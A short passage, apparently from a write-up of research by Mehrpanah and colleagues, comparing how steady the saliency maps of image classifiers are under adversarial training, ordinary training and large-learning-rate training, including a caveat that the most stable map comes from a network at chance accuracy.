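A large learning rate alone gave steadier maps than adversarial training, without extra computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues think this happens because large steps tend to settle in flatter regions of the loss, which, under some assumptions, also makes the network's output curve less as the image changes. The scores vary widely between images (the standard deviation for the ordinary network is 0.5), but the ranking of these four networks is statistically significant. On a vision transformer the differences were much smaller, with sensitivities of 0.11 for ordinary training, 0.08 for adversarial training and 0.07 for the large learning rate.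 The main comparison does not include accuracy under attack, so it is unclear whether the networks with the steadiest maps also resist attacks on their predictions.

The most stable map in the table comes from a network with 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. Replacing the activation function after training destroyed what the network had learned and left a gradient that hardly changes direction.
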